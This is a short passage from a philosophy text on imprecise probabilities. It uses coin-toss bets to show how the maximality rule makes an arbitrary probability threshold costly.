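An arbitrary line does more harm under maximality than under a single function. Suppose the sure sum with the ten-toss bet is 5p. If the agent's lowest probability for heads is 0.051, she must take the single-toss bet, and if it is 0.049, she may take either. Elsewhere in her range the single-toss bet is worth up to 65p more, but this does not affect where the verdict changes. Someone with a single probability also changes her verdict at an exact point, but the two bets are worth the same to her there, so a small error in placing that point loses her almost nothing.

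How much the position of the boundary matters depends on how she uses the rule. She may take the single-toss bet on either side of the boundary, so its position affects her only if she would otherwise have taken the ten-toss bet. If she uses the rule to eliminate options and then looks for reasons to choose among the rest, she will rarely need to know exactly where the boundary is. But if she treats every permitted option as equally reasonable, a difference of 0.002 in one probability can cost her 65p on a £1 bet.
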